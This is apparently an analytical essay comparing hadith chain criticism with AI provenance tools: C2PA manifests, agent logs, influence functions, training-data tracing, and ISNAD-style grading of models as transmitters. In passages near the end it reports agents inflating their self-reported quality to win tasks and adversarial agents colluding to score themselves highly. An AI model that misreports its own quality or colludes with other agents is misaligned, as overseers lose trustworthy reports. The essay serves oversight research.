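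To check the file, a program recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It also checks the signature and whether the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. An independent service can add a timestamp showing that the file and manifest existed by a certain date. If the longer version of a hadith's chain had such a timestamp from Malik's lifetime, Schacht could not have argued that someone extended the chain later.

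Manifests can form chains too, because an editor who builds a new file from older ones can include the older files' manifests in the new one. The C2PA specification allows the editor to remove some statements from an earlier manifest, such as where a photograph was taken, but the editor must note what kind of statement was removed. The editor may not remove the list of edits or the hash. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, as they could when a Successor said "the Prophet said" without naming anyone in between.

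A valid signature shows who vouched for the file and that nobody has changed the signed contents since. It does not show that the contents are true, as C2PA itself states. If the technician counted two sensor alarms as failures, a signed photograph of the log will contain the wrong number, and its signature will still be valid.

The signer can also mislead readers by omitting information. The specification does not require the field that marks an image as AI-generated, so ordinary editing software can give a generated image a valid manifest that does not mention how it was made. This does not require breaking any cryptography. The current specifications also do not meet C2PA's own security goals, which makes them a poor basis for legal evidence or financial disclosures.

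C2PA accepts that some edits will go unrecorded, because it holds that people can still trust a file with gaps in its history if they trust the most recent signer. Hadith critics accepted gaps in a report's history only from a few narrators, such as Ibn Uyayna, whose habits they had studied.

### When the manifest disappears

Anyone can remove a C2PA manifest completely, and the standard offers no protection against this. Social media platforms often remove manifests without bad intent when they resize or compress images. Even if the old manifest survived, its hash would no longer match the new file.

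C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository and use the image to find it. The software can hide an identifier in the image as an invisible watermark, or compute from the image's content a fingerprint that stays similar after small changes. Fingerprints can match the wrong image, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result. The remedy works only if someone stored the manifest beforehand.

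Without a stored copy of its manifest, a stripped file looks like one that never had a manifest, and very few files ever had one. *C2PA content credentials*, from the news media standards body IPTC, reports that only 15 of the 6,845 images in its 2026 survey (0.22%) had a manifest. A missing manifest is therefore very weak evidence that an image is fake.

Platforms may also fail to read labels that survive. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* describes a March 2026 test in which Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta had marked the images with another metadata standard.

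A more basic difficulty for claim chains is that the hash covers a file, while an AI system usually passes on a sentence. If a model reads a signed log and writes "The pump failed 14 times in 2025", the technician's signature does not cover that sentence. The software could sign the finished report and list the log as one of its ingredients, but this would be the software's own statement about what went into the report and would not show that the figure came from the log.

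### Tracing what a model remembers

Logs and signatures don't identify the source of the sentence about replacing the seals every year if a model wrote it from memory. A log of the model call contains the prompt and the response, but the source is somewhere in the training data.

The obvious test would be to train the model again without a particular document and see whether it still produced the sentence. Doing this for every document is far too expensive, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017. Let θ be the model's parameters after training, and let L(z) be its loss on document z, which measures how badly it predicts the text. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and f is a score for the sentence, such as the logarithm of its probability. If training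 had given z slightly more weight, the score would have changed at the rate:

−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The last factor describes how z pushes on the parameters. Multiplying it by −H⁻¹ gives how far the parameters would move before training settled again, and the first factor converts that movement into a change in the score. Multiplying the result by −1/n estimates the effect of removing z from a training set of n documents.

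A small model shows how close the estimate can be. Suppose five documents say that seals last 10, 10, 10, 12 and 18 months, and the model learns a single number by minimising half the squared error. It learns the average, 12. For this model H is 1, and the last document's gradient is 12 − 18 = −6. The formula gives 6, so removing the document should change the answer by −6/5, to 10.8. Retraining on the other four documents gives 10.5.

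The formula fits language models less well because it assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, and developers normally stop earlier. For a model with 10 billion parameters, H would have 10²⁰ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need a gradient for every document they consider, and computing gradients for all the training data takes about as much computation as another round of training on it. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied an approximation to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that a document's estimated influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the query.

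Text matching takes much less computation. OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI presented in 2025, finds long or unusual stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data and shows the documents that contain them. The data is indexed, so the tool can search trillions of tokens, or pieces of words, within seconds.

A passage that matches a model's statement may not have caused it. "Replace the seals every year" may appear on thousands of pages, and removing the one OLMoTrace displays from the training data would probably not change the model's answer. The model may also have learned the rule from a manual that says "fit new seals at twelve-month intervals", which an exact search would miss. Or the statement may come from a general tendency to recommend yearly maintenance. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes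 of the answer or as evidence for it.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang and colleagues compared a gradient-based method with ordinary keyword search, using a model with 8 billion parameters and more than 160 billion tokens of training text. The gradient-based method was better at finding passages that affected the model's predictions, while keyword search was better at finding passages that contained the fact. Some of the influential passages did not contain the fact and only made certain names or types of answer more likely. An overseer checking whether seals really need replacing every year should therefore use keyword search, and a developer investigating why the model produced that claim should use the gradient-based method.

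Both methods require the training data, and influence functions also require the model's parameters. Companies that sell leading models generally publish neither, so most overseers can't use either method on the models they rely on.

### How the tools compare with an isnad

The table describes the records themselves. Hadith critics graded the narrators in an isnad separately, and an overseer can grade the links in a log the same way.

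| Record | Names every link? | Shows contiguity? | Grades the links? | Judges the content? | Resists forgery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isnad | In principle, but narrators could leave people out | Partly, through its wording | No | No | Poorly, since anyone could attach a good chain to a false report |
| PROV trace or agent log | Every step that the software logs | For documents, but not for single claims | No | No | Only if someone signs or otherwise protects it |
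| Content Credentials | Only steps that a participating tool recorded | For files, if every step has a manifest | Checks the signer's certificate, but not the signer's accuracy | No | Detects changes to signed files, but does not prevent removal or false statements |
| Influence functions and text matching | No, they suggest training documents | No, though influence functions estimate dependence | No | No | Poorly, since text that someone planted in the training data can also score or match |

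A good agent log is clearly better than an isnad at showing that a chain of transmission is unbroken. Hadith critics often had to infer that a student had heard a report from his teacher, whereas the log contains the exact text that one model passed to the next. But none of these tools grades how accurate each link is, which was most of what the critics did.

### Recording without grading

C2PA has a rule that its specifications should not judge whether provenance data is good or bad. This neutrality lets a company and its regulator use the same log even if they disagree about how reliable a model is. Logging also takes less work than grading, because the software only copies what it already handles, whereas a person or another model must examine each link to grade it. An overseer can revise a grade years later but can't recover a step that nobody logged. Ibn Adi, for example, could overturn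 earlier critics' verdicts on narrators because the narrators' reports had survived.

Wang and colleagues point out that detailed logs take up storage and may contain passwords, personal data and confidential documents. A company that deletes such material to protect its users may also delete information an auditor needs.

The main objection to neutrality is that an overseer can't tell from a record alone what to believe. The pump trace lists an extraction tool and three models, but it doesn't show how often the tool misreads handwriting or how often the second model confuses the two plants. An isnad was no more helpful to someone who knew nothing about the people in it. Ibn al-Mubarak could reject the hadith about fasting for one's parents because he knew when al-Hajjaj ibn Dinar had lived, which the chain did not show.

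People can also read too much into a bare record. C2PA calls provenance information "trusted" if the signer's certificate leads back to the trust list. A reader who sees that word next to a photograph may well think it applies to what the photograph shows.

*Design Sketches* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes a tool that would let readers tap any claim in an article or an AI's answer and see a tree of its sources, with a reliability score for each link. Software would split documents into single claims, follow their citations and estimate unstated connections. It would lower the scores for circular citations and known conflicts of interest. Public databases would hold assessments of commonly cited sources, and people could endorse or dispute individual links.

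A related proposal would score public figures on their past statements. It allows for someone being reliable on one topic but not another, much as hadith critics graded a narrator separately for each teacher. Forethought estimates that assessing one person's record would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars.

These are sketches, with no test results. Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier but warns that errors could accumulate when models trace claims through many steps. By Hooper's multiplication rule, a model that identified each source correctly 95% of the time would trace a ten-link chain without error only about 60% of the time. Forethought also concedes that credibility is more subjective than provenance, so people may distrust the credibility scores even if they accept the tree.

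Forethought would treat a model's output as weak evidence if it gave no sources, which would give developers a reason to make their systems easier to audit. It would also give them a reason to make unsourced claims look sourced, much as the demand for full isnads gave people a reason to invent names. To avoid rewarding a model for adding a plausible citation after writing the sentence, a scoring system would have to check the link between each claim and its source, either against logs or by rerunning steps with changed inputs.

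## Trials of systems that grade the models in a chain

A log records which tools and models handled a claim, but an overseer also needs to know how far to trust each of them. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, July 2026) describes a system that grades transmitters and uses the grades to decide which claims reach the reader. Raja tested it on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks and released it as a free program called ISNAD.

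### How the system reaches a decision

Raja keeps a registry with a separate grade for each transmitter in each subject area. He counts original sources as transmitters and treats each combination of model version and prompt as a separate transmitter. The grades are "reliable", "acceptable", "weak" and "rejected". New transmitters, including new versions of a model, start ungraded. Tests, audits of earlier claims, contradictions with other sources and human reviewers' verdicts can change a grade. Raja leaves the exact thresholds to each user because he has no data from working systems to set them.

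The grade of a chain follows from the grades of its transmitters:

- A chain with a missing step can be no better than weak, even if every recorded transmitter is reliable.
- The weakest-link rule applies to complete chains.
- A model that composes new text can raise the chain's grade by repairing an error, but no higher than the model's own grade, and only if corroboration supports the repair.
- Independent chains that carry the same claim can raise the grade up to a cap, provided at least one of them meets a minimum grade.

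Suppose the extraction tool is weak on handwriting and reads 14 as 140, and the summarising model changes the figure back to 14. The chain's grade stays weak unless other evidence supports the correction. If a storeroom record shows parts for 14 repairs, for example, the chain's grade can rise to that of the summarising model.

A separate checker compares the claim's content with what the system already holds. Raja combines its verdict with the chain's grade in a matrix:

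| Chain | Content agrees | Content contradicts | Checker can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: complete, all transmitters reliable | Serve | Send to a person | Serve with a caveat |
| Good: complete, at least one transmitter acceptable or ungraded | Serve with a caveat | Send to a person | Send to a person |
| Weak: a weak transmitter or a missing step | Hold and look for corroboration | Quarantine | Send to a person |
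| Forged: a rejected transmitter | Reject | Reject | Reject |

In the pump example, suppose every transmitter is reliable on maintenance records except the second model, which is acceptable. The chain behind the figure of 14 is then good. If the system has the storeroom record, it gives the reader the figure with a caveat. If it has nothing else about the pump's failures, it sends the claim to a person, who will probably have to open the log.

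The claim also goes to a person if the manufacturer's bulletin gives a lower figure. That person may find that both figures are right because the bulletin covers a different period. Raja came across many cases like this when an earlier version of the system was run on physics textbooks and found 19 genuine contradictions, none of which was an error. For example, one book gave momentum as mass times velocity and another gave a different formula for light.

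If the software failed to log the merging step, the chain would be weak. The system would then hold the figure unless the storeroom record agreed with it and qualified as an independent chain. A contradiction from the bulletin would now put the claim in quarantine.

The merging step causes a further difficulty because Raja defines a chain as a single ordered sequence, but the second model worked from three documents. If all three count as transmitters, an overseer who rejects the sister plant's inspection report must also reject the figure of 14, which came from the log. If only the log counts, someone must first establish that the figure came from it. ISNAD 3.2, released in October 2026, can record branching chains, but such a record, like a PROV trace, does not settle which documents count as transmitters.

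### The test on physics textbooks

Raja used a DeepSeek model to extract 10,000 claims from each of two sets of physics textbooks. A program then randomly assigned each claim to one of two scrapers (extraction tools) and one of two "ingestion" models. These four transmitters were only labels with different fault rates, which the program applied by corrupting claims with changes such as swapped digits, flipped signs and dropped negations. The system used 30% of the claims to learn the grades and made decisions about the other 14,001.

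Raja repeated the test ten times with five subject areas, so each transmitter could earn 50 grades:

| Transmitter | Planted fault rate | Grades earned |
|---|---|---|
| Newer scraper | 1% | Reliable in all 50 cases |
| Better ingestion model | 2% | Acceptable in all 50 cases |
| Worse ingestion model | 15% | Rejected in 49 cases, weak in 1 |
| Older scraper | 18% | None |

The system quarantined 4,057 claims because a rejected transmitter had handled them. It served no corrupted claims, but its coverage was only 4.8%, or about 670 claims.

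Raja had planned to compare the system with a baseline that served the claims with the highest confidence scores. The baseline had error rates of 15% to 16% at coverage levels from 20% to 90%, but his system could not reach even 20% coverage, so he draws no conclusion about which is better. Even at equal coverage, the comparison would not have been very informative, because the baseline was in effect choosing claims at random. A formula computed the confidence scores from the wording of each claim before the program planted any faults, so the scores could not help to find the faults.

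By definition, the program quarantines every chain with a rejected transmitter, so only a bug could have produced a different result. The quarantines are therefore little evidence for the weakest-link rule, though Raja presents them as validation of it. A more informative result is that the registry classified the worse ingestion model as unreliable without access to the list of planted faults.

The number of quarantined claims, 4,057, is also puzzling. With random assignment, the worse ingestion model should have handled about half of the 14,001 claims. Since the registry rejected that model in 49 of 50 cases, the system should have quarantined nearly 7,000 claims.

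Raja's explanation for missing the older scraper, that it never handled enough claims in the learning set to receive a grade in any subject, has a similar problem. Each scraper should have handled about half of the claims. Even in optics, the smallest subject, that is about 109 claims in the learning set, and the newer scraper received a grade there every time. Raja also describes the older scraper as one of the largest sources of planted faults, so something other than a shortage of claims must have kept it ungraded.

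The failure matters because a chain can be graded good even if it includes an ungraded transmitter. The worst of the four transmitters could therefore lower a chain's grade no more than the one with a 2% fault rate could. Raja recommends that users track how much evidence they have for each grade and treat a persistent lack of evidence as a risk.

Chain grading alone can't explain why the system served no corrupted claims. Even the two best transmitters together would corrupt about 3% of claims, or about 20 of the 670. Either the content checker or the reviewer must have caught those. The test used a simulated reviewer that never made a mistake, and no overseer can count on having one like that.

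### Why the content checker held everything up

The content checker compared the words in two texts and looked for negations. On most textbook sentences, it could not tell whether the claim agreed with what the system held. When the checker cannot tell, the system lets a sound chain through with a caveat but sends a good chain to a person.

No chain in the test could be sound, because every chain included one of the two ingestion models and the registry graded neither reliable. A good chain needed clear agreement from a checker that seldom gave it. If the registry had graded the better ingestion model reliable, its chains through the newer scraper could have gone out with a caveat. Those chains account for about 24% of all claims, after allowing for the 5% of chains that Raja deliberately left incomplete. Based on the planted fault rates, about 3% of them would have been corrupted, compared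 with about 15% for the baseline at similar coverage. The checker and the strict grade for a model that was wrong 2% of the time therefore both limited how many claims could go out.

Reported coverage never exceeded 4.8% in the comparison with the baseline, although Raja let the simulated reviewer examine up to 50% of claims. It ranged from 7.1% to 10.0% in a second analysis, in which he varied how much adverse evidence it took to lower a grade. The registry recovered at most two of the four grades in that analysis, not three. ISNAD's *Isnād–Rijāl Framework*, the guide to version 2.0.7, states that grading transmitters in advance raises coverage from about 5% to about 10%. The two analyses may have differed in whether transmitters had grades at the start.

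Coverage fell from 10.0% when the system audited 10 or 20 claims for each transmitter and subject to 5.9% when it audited 40 or more. Raja attributes this to a rule that penalizes reliable transmitters too harshly as evidence accumulates. A rule that counts faults would do this, because even a transmitter with a fault rate of 2% will eventually reach any fixed number of faults. Later versions of ISNAD estimate the fault rate instead.

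### What later versions of the program reveal

The published coverage figures have risen and fallen substantially. ISNAD's *Isnād–Rijāl Framework* for version 1.0.2 gave a figure of about 50% with a working checker. The guide to ISNAD 2.0.1 repeated this figure and added that the checker found 36% of claims in agreement and 4% in contradiction. According to the guide to version 3.2, the checker that runs without a language model now serves nothing because it can only detect contradictions.

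A reader of Raja's paper on the website Hugging Face asked whether he had rerun the test with a checker based on a language model. The guide to ISNAD 3.2 partly answers this question by reporting that that checker made no mistakes of this kind in 60 cases but accepted 39.1% of the corrupted claims in the textbook test as consistent.

The checker could still be useful in combination with chain grades. If 3% of the claims from the two best transmitters are corrupted and the checker accepts 39.1% of those, about 1.2% of the claims it passes will be wrong, provided it passes every correct claim. If it passes only half of the correct claims, the error rate doubles to about 2.4%. The checker may well reject too many correct claims. On RAGTruth, a collection of model responses with known errors, a checker that ISNAD uses caught 96.0% of the responses with unsupported content but also flagged 49.9%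 of those without any.

The program has also become stricter about ungraded transmitters. A complete chain that includes one counts as good in the paper but weak in version 3.2. This change would have kept the older scraper from passing as acceptable, but it also means that a new system serves nothing until someone supplies grades.

In one statement, the guide goes further than the evidence by calling a model's confidence in its own answers useless for deciding which claims to serve because confidence is "uncorrelated with defects". Raja explicitly declines to draw this conclusion in the paper, since the confidence scores in his test did not come from a model's assessment of its own work.

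Raja had to test corroboration separately because the two sets of textbooks seldom made matching statements. He paired sentences with similar meanings from different sources and labelled one chain in each pair as weak. The program raised the grade for all 603 pairs from two versions of Wikipedia and all 104 pairs from physics textbooks. It correctly left the grade unchanged in eight control cases, such as chains with a shared source. But when Raja inspected a sample of the Wikipedia pairs, only 65% clearly stated the same fact, and the program had treated the rest as corroboration too.

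ISNAD 3.2's test for hidden shared sources wrongly discounts 37.5% of independent agreements. It also can't detect when two models make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data.

In a further test, the program graded 575,060 hadith chains, and its grades were compared with those from a set of rules based on Ibn Hajar's ranking of narrators. The agreement was 0.871 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both sets of grades come from rules applied to the same narrators, so the result shows that the program follows the convention. According to the guide, it does not show agreement with hadith scholars.

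### Grading reports and narrators together

Raja's registry relies on audits to learn who is reliable. Ghriss (2025), in *Crowdsourced Information Authentication*, proposes an algorithm that estimates the reliability of narrators and the authenticity of their reports from each other, as truth-discovery methods do. It works as follows:

1. Give each chain the score of its least reliable narrator.
2. Take the chains for a report from strongest to weakest, and discount each for its overlap with those already counted. The overlap of two chains is the number of links they share, divided by the number of different links in the two together.
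3. Add up the discounted scores and multiply by an expert's score for the content, which is 0 for an impossible report. If the result is S, the report's authenticity is S/(S + α).
4. Give each narrator a new score by adding up the authenticity of the report in each of his chains and dividing by the number of chains plus δ.
5. Repeat with the new scores until they stop changing.

Increasing the constant α lowers the authenticity score of every report, and increasing the constant δ lowers narrators' scores, especially for narrators with few reports.

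In Ghriss's example, Ali starts with a reliability of 0.9, Bob with 0.6 and Carol with 0.5. Ali tells both Bob and Carol that the Prophet advised people to seek knowledge even in China. Carol also attributes to Ali the claim that the Prophet used a compass for prayer, and the expert scores this claim at 0.

For the saying about China, Bob's chain scores 0.6 and Carol's scores 0.5. The chains share one of three links, so only two thirds of Carol's score counts, and the total is 0.93. With α at 0.5, the saying's authenticity after one round is 0.93/(0.93 + 0.5), or 0.65.

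The table shows where the scores settle for different constants:

| α | δ | Saying about China | Ali | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ghriss gives Ali and Bob scores of 0.21 in the third case, but by the steps above, their scores fall to 0.21 in the third round and keep falling to 0.15.

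Carol scores lowest in each of the first three cases, as Ghriss intended. Much of the rest of the result depends on the constants. Bob, who passed on nothing false, can rank above Ali, level with him or below him. Ali's initial reputation doesn't affect the settled scores. He shares the blame for the compass story, although Carol may have made it up.

With stronger damping, every score falls to zero. The same happens under the condition that Ghriss gives for guaranteeing that the scores settle. Under that condition, the algorithm can settle at only one set of scores, and that set must be all zeros because scores that are all zero stay at zero in the next round. The exception would be a chain whose narrators all had grades that the algorithm could not change.

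The discount for overlap doesn't stop a shared link from inflating a report's score. If a hundred students, each with a reliability of 0.6, all cited Ali, every student after the first would get the same discount as Carol. With α at 0.5, the report's authenticity after one round would be 0.99, higher than Ali's reliability of 0.9. Hawramani's HadithRank avoids this error when the shared link is at the start of the chains.

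### Records and self-descriptions

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, test a system in which agents answer questions as a team. The system scores each agent's credibility by its contributions to earlier answers and uses that score to weight its later ones. They report that this helps even when most of the agents are adversarial. In that case, something outside the team has to judge the earlier answers, because the majority could otherwise collude to give itself the best scores.

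Credibility scoring suits agents that work in parallel, because a good agent can outvote a bad one. It works poorly in a sequence such as the one behind the pump report. If the second model attaches the figure of 14 to the wrong pump, giving the third model more weight won't correct the error. Raja's weakest-link rule is meant for such sequences.

Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated a system that uses agents' own grades, which are easier to get, and sends each task to the agent that claims the highest quality. Three of the ten agents exaggerated enough to outrank all the honest ones, so they received every task. The average quality of the work was 0.55, compared with 0.68 when the system chose agents at random and 0.95 when it knew their true quality.

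The result depends on how many agents exaggerate and by how much. Prakash tried 36 combinations, and relying on self-reported quality was worse than random choice in only 10 of them. Self-reports can still be better than random choice if few agents exaggerate or the exaggeration is small.

Prakash's test with real models covered only ten tasks. It used Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and a second copy of Haiku with instructions to answer in one or two sentences. This restricted copy had the highest self-reported quality. Choosing models by self-reported quality gave an average score of 8.90 out of 10, compared with 9.30 for choosing at random. Always choosing Sonnet, the best model, also scored 9.30, even though Sonnet was the judge. The test therefore suggests that trusting false claims may lower scores, but it shows no benefit from knowing the true ranking.

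Prakash proposes labelling each quality score by its origin: the agent's own claim, its observed performance, a trusted third party's assessment or an external benchmark. An overseer could then ignore the scores that agents claim for themselves. The system cannot yet verify who issued an assessment.

### Whether a model can hold a grade

All of these systems assume that a transmitter's past performance helps predict how reliable its next claim will be. One objection is that models' performance varies too much between tasks, runs and versions for this to work. Raja replies that this variation is a reason to give each model broad grades by subject and update them, instead of storing one precise number.

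Variation from run to run is the least serious part of the objection. A registry needs an estimate of the share of claims a model gets wrong, and that share can be stable even if nobody can predict which run will fail.

Broad grades also need less evidence than precise ones. In an audit of 20 claims, a model with an error rate of 2% has a 67% chance of making no mistakes, while a model with an error rate of 15% has only a 4% chance. A small audit can therefore expose many bad transmitters. But to be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below 1%, an overseer must audit about 300 claims without finding a mistake. Certifying a model in five subjects would take about 1,500 claims, and the audit would have to start again with each new version of the model.

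The audit takes little work if the overseer has documents with known answers and a program that can compare the results overnight. If a person has to judge each claim, it takes so much work that the developer may release the next version before the audit is finished.

A single grade for a category does not help when a model's performance varies within it. Suppose the summarising model gets 2% of claims from short logs wrong and 15% of claims from long ones. No one grade on maintenance records would be right for both. The overseer could split the category by length, but would then need separate evidence for each part. Raja's test can't show how common this problem is, because each of his four transmitters had a fixed fault rate in every subject.

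Renewal also has a drawback, because an update can stop the system from serving anything if every new version starts ungraded and the program treats ungraded transmitters as weak. ISNAD 3.2 offers a reasonable compromise. It can serve claims from a transmitter whose grade rests only on prior expectations, but always with a caveat. The program can also look up the grade a transmitter held on a given date, so a model that deteriorates in May does not discredit its work from April. Raja considers scheduled retesting mandatory for models that a company hosts and may change without notice.

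The reply to the objection is therefore convincing for narrow, repetitive jobs that an overseer can easily test, such as extracting figures from typed logs. It is much less convincing for a model that merges unfamiliar documents, because past audits may contain few similar cases.

Honesty is harder to grade than accuracy. In ISNAD, a transmitter can recover from a low grade for inaccuracy, but a failure of integrity stays on its record permanently. The critics treated liars similarly, but a model, unlike a person, can be replaced by a new version that starts with a clean record even if it has inherited the fault. An overseer should therefore keep the old record and test the new version for the same behaviour.
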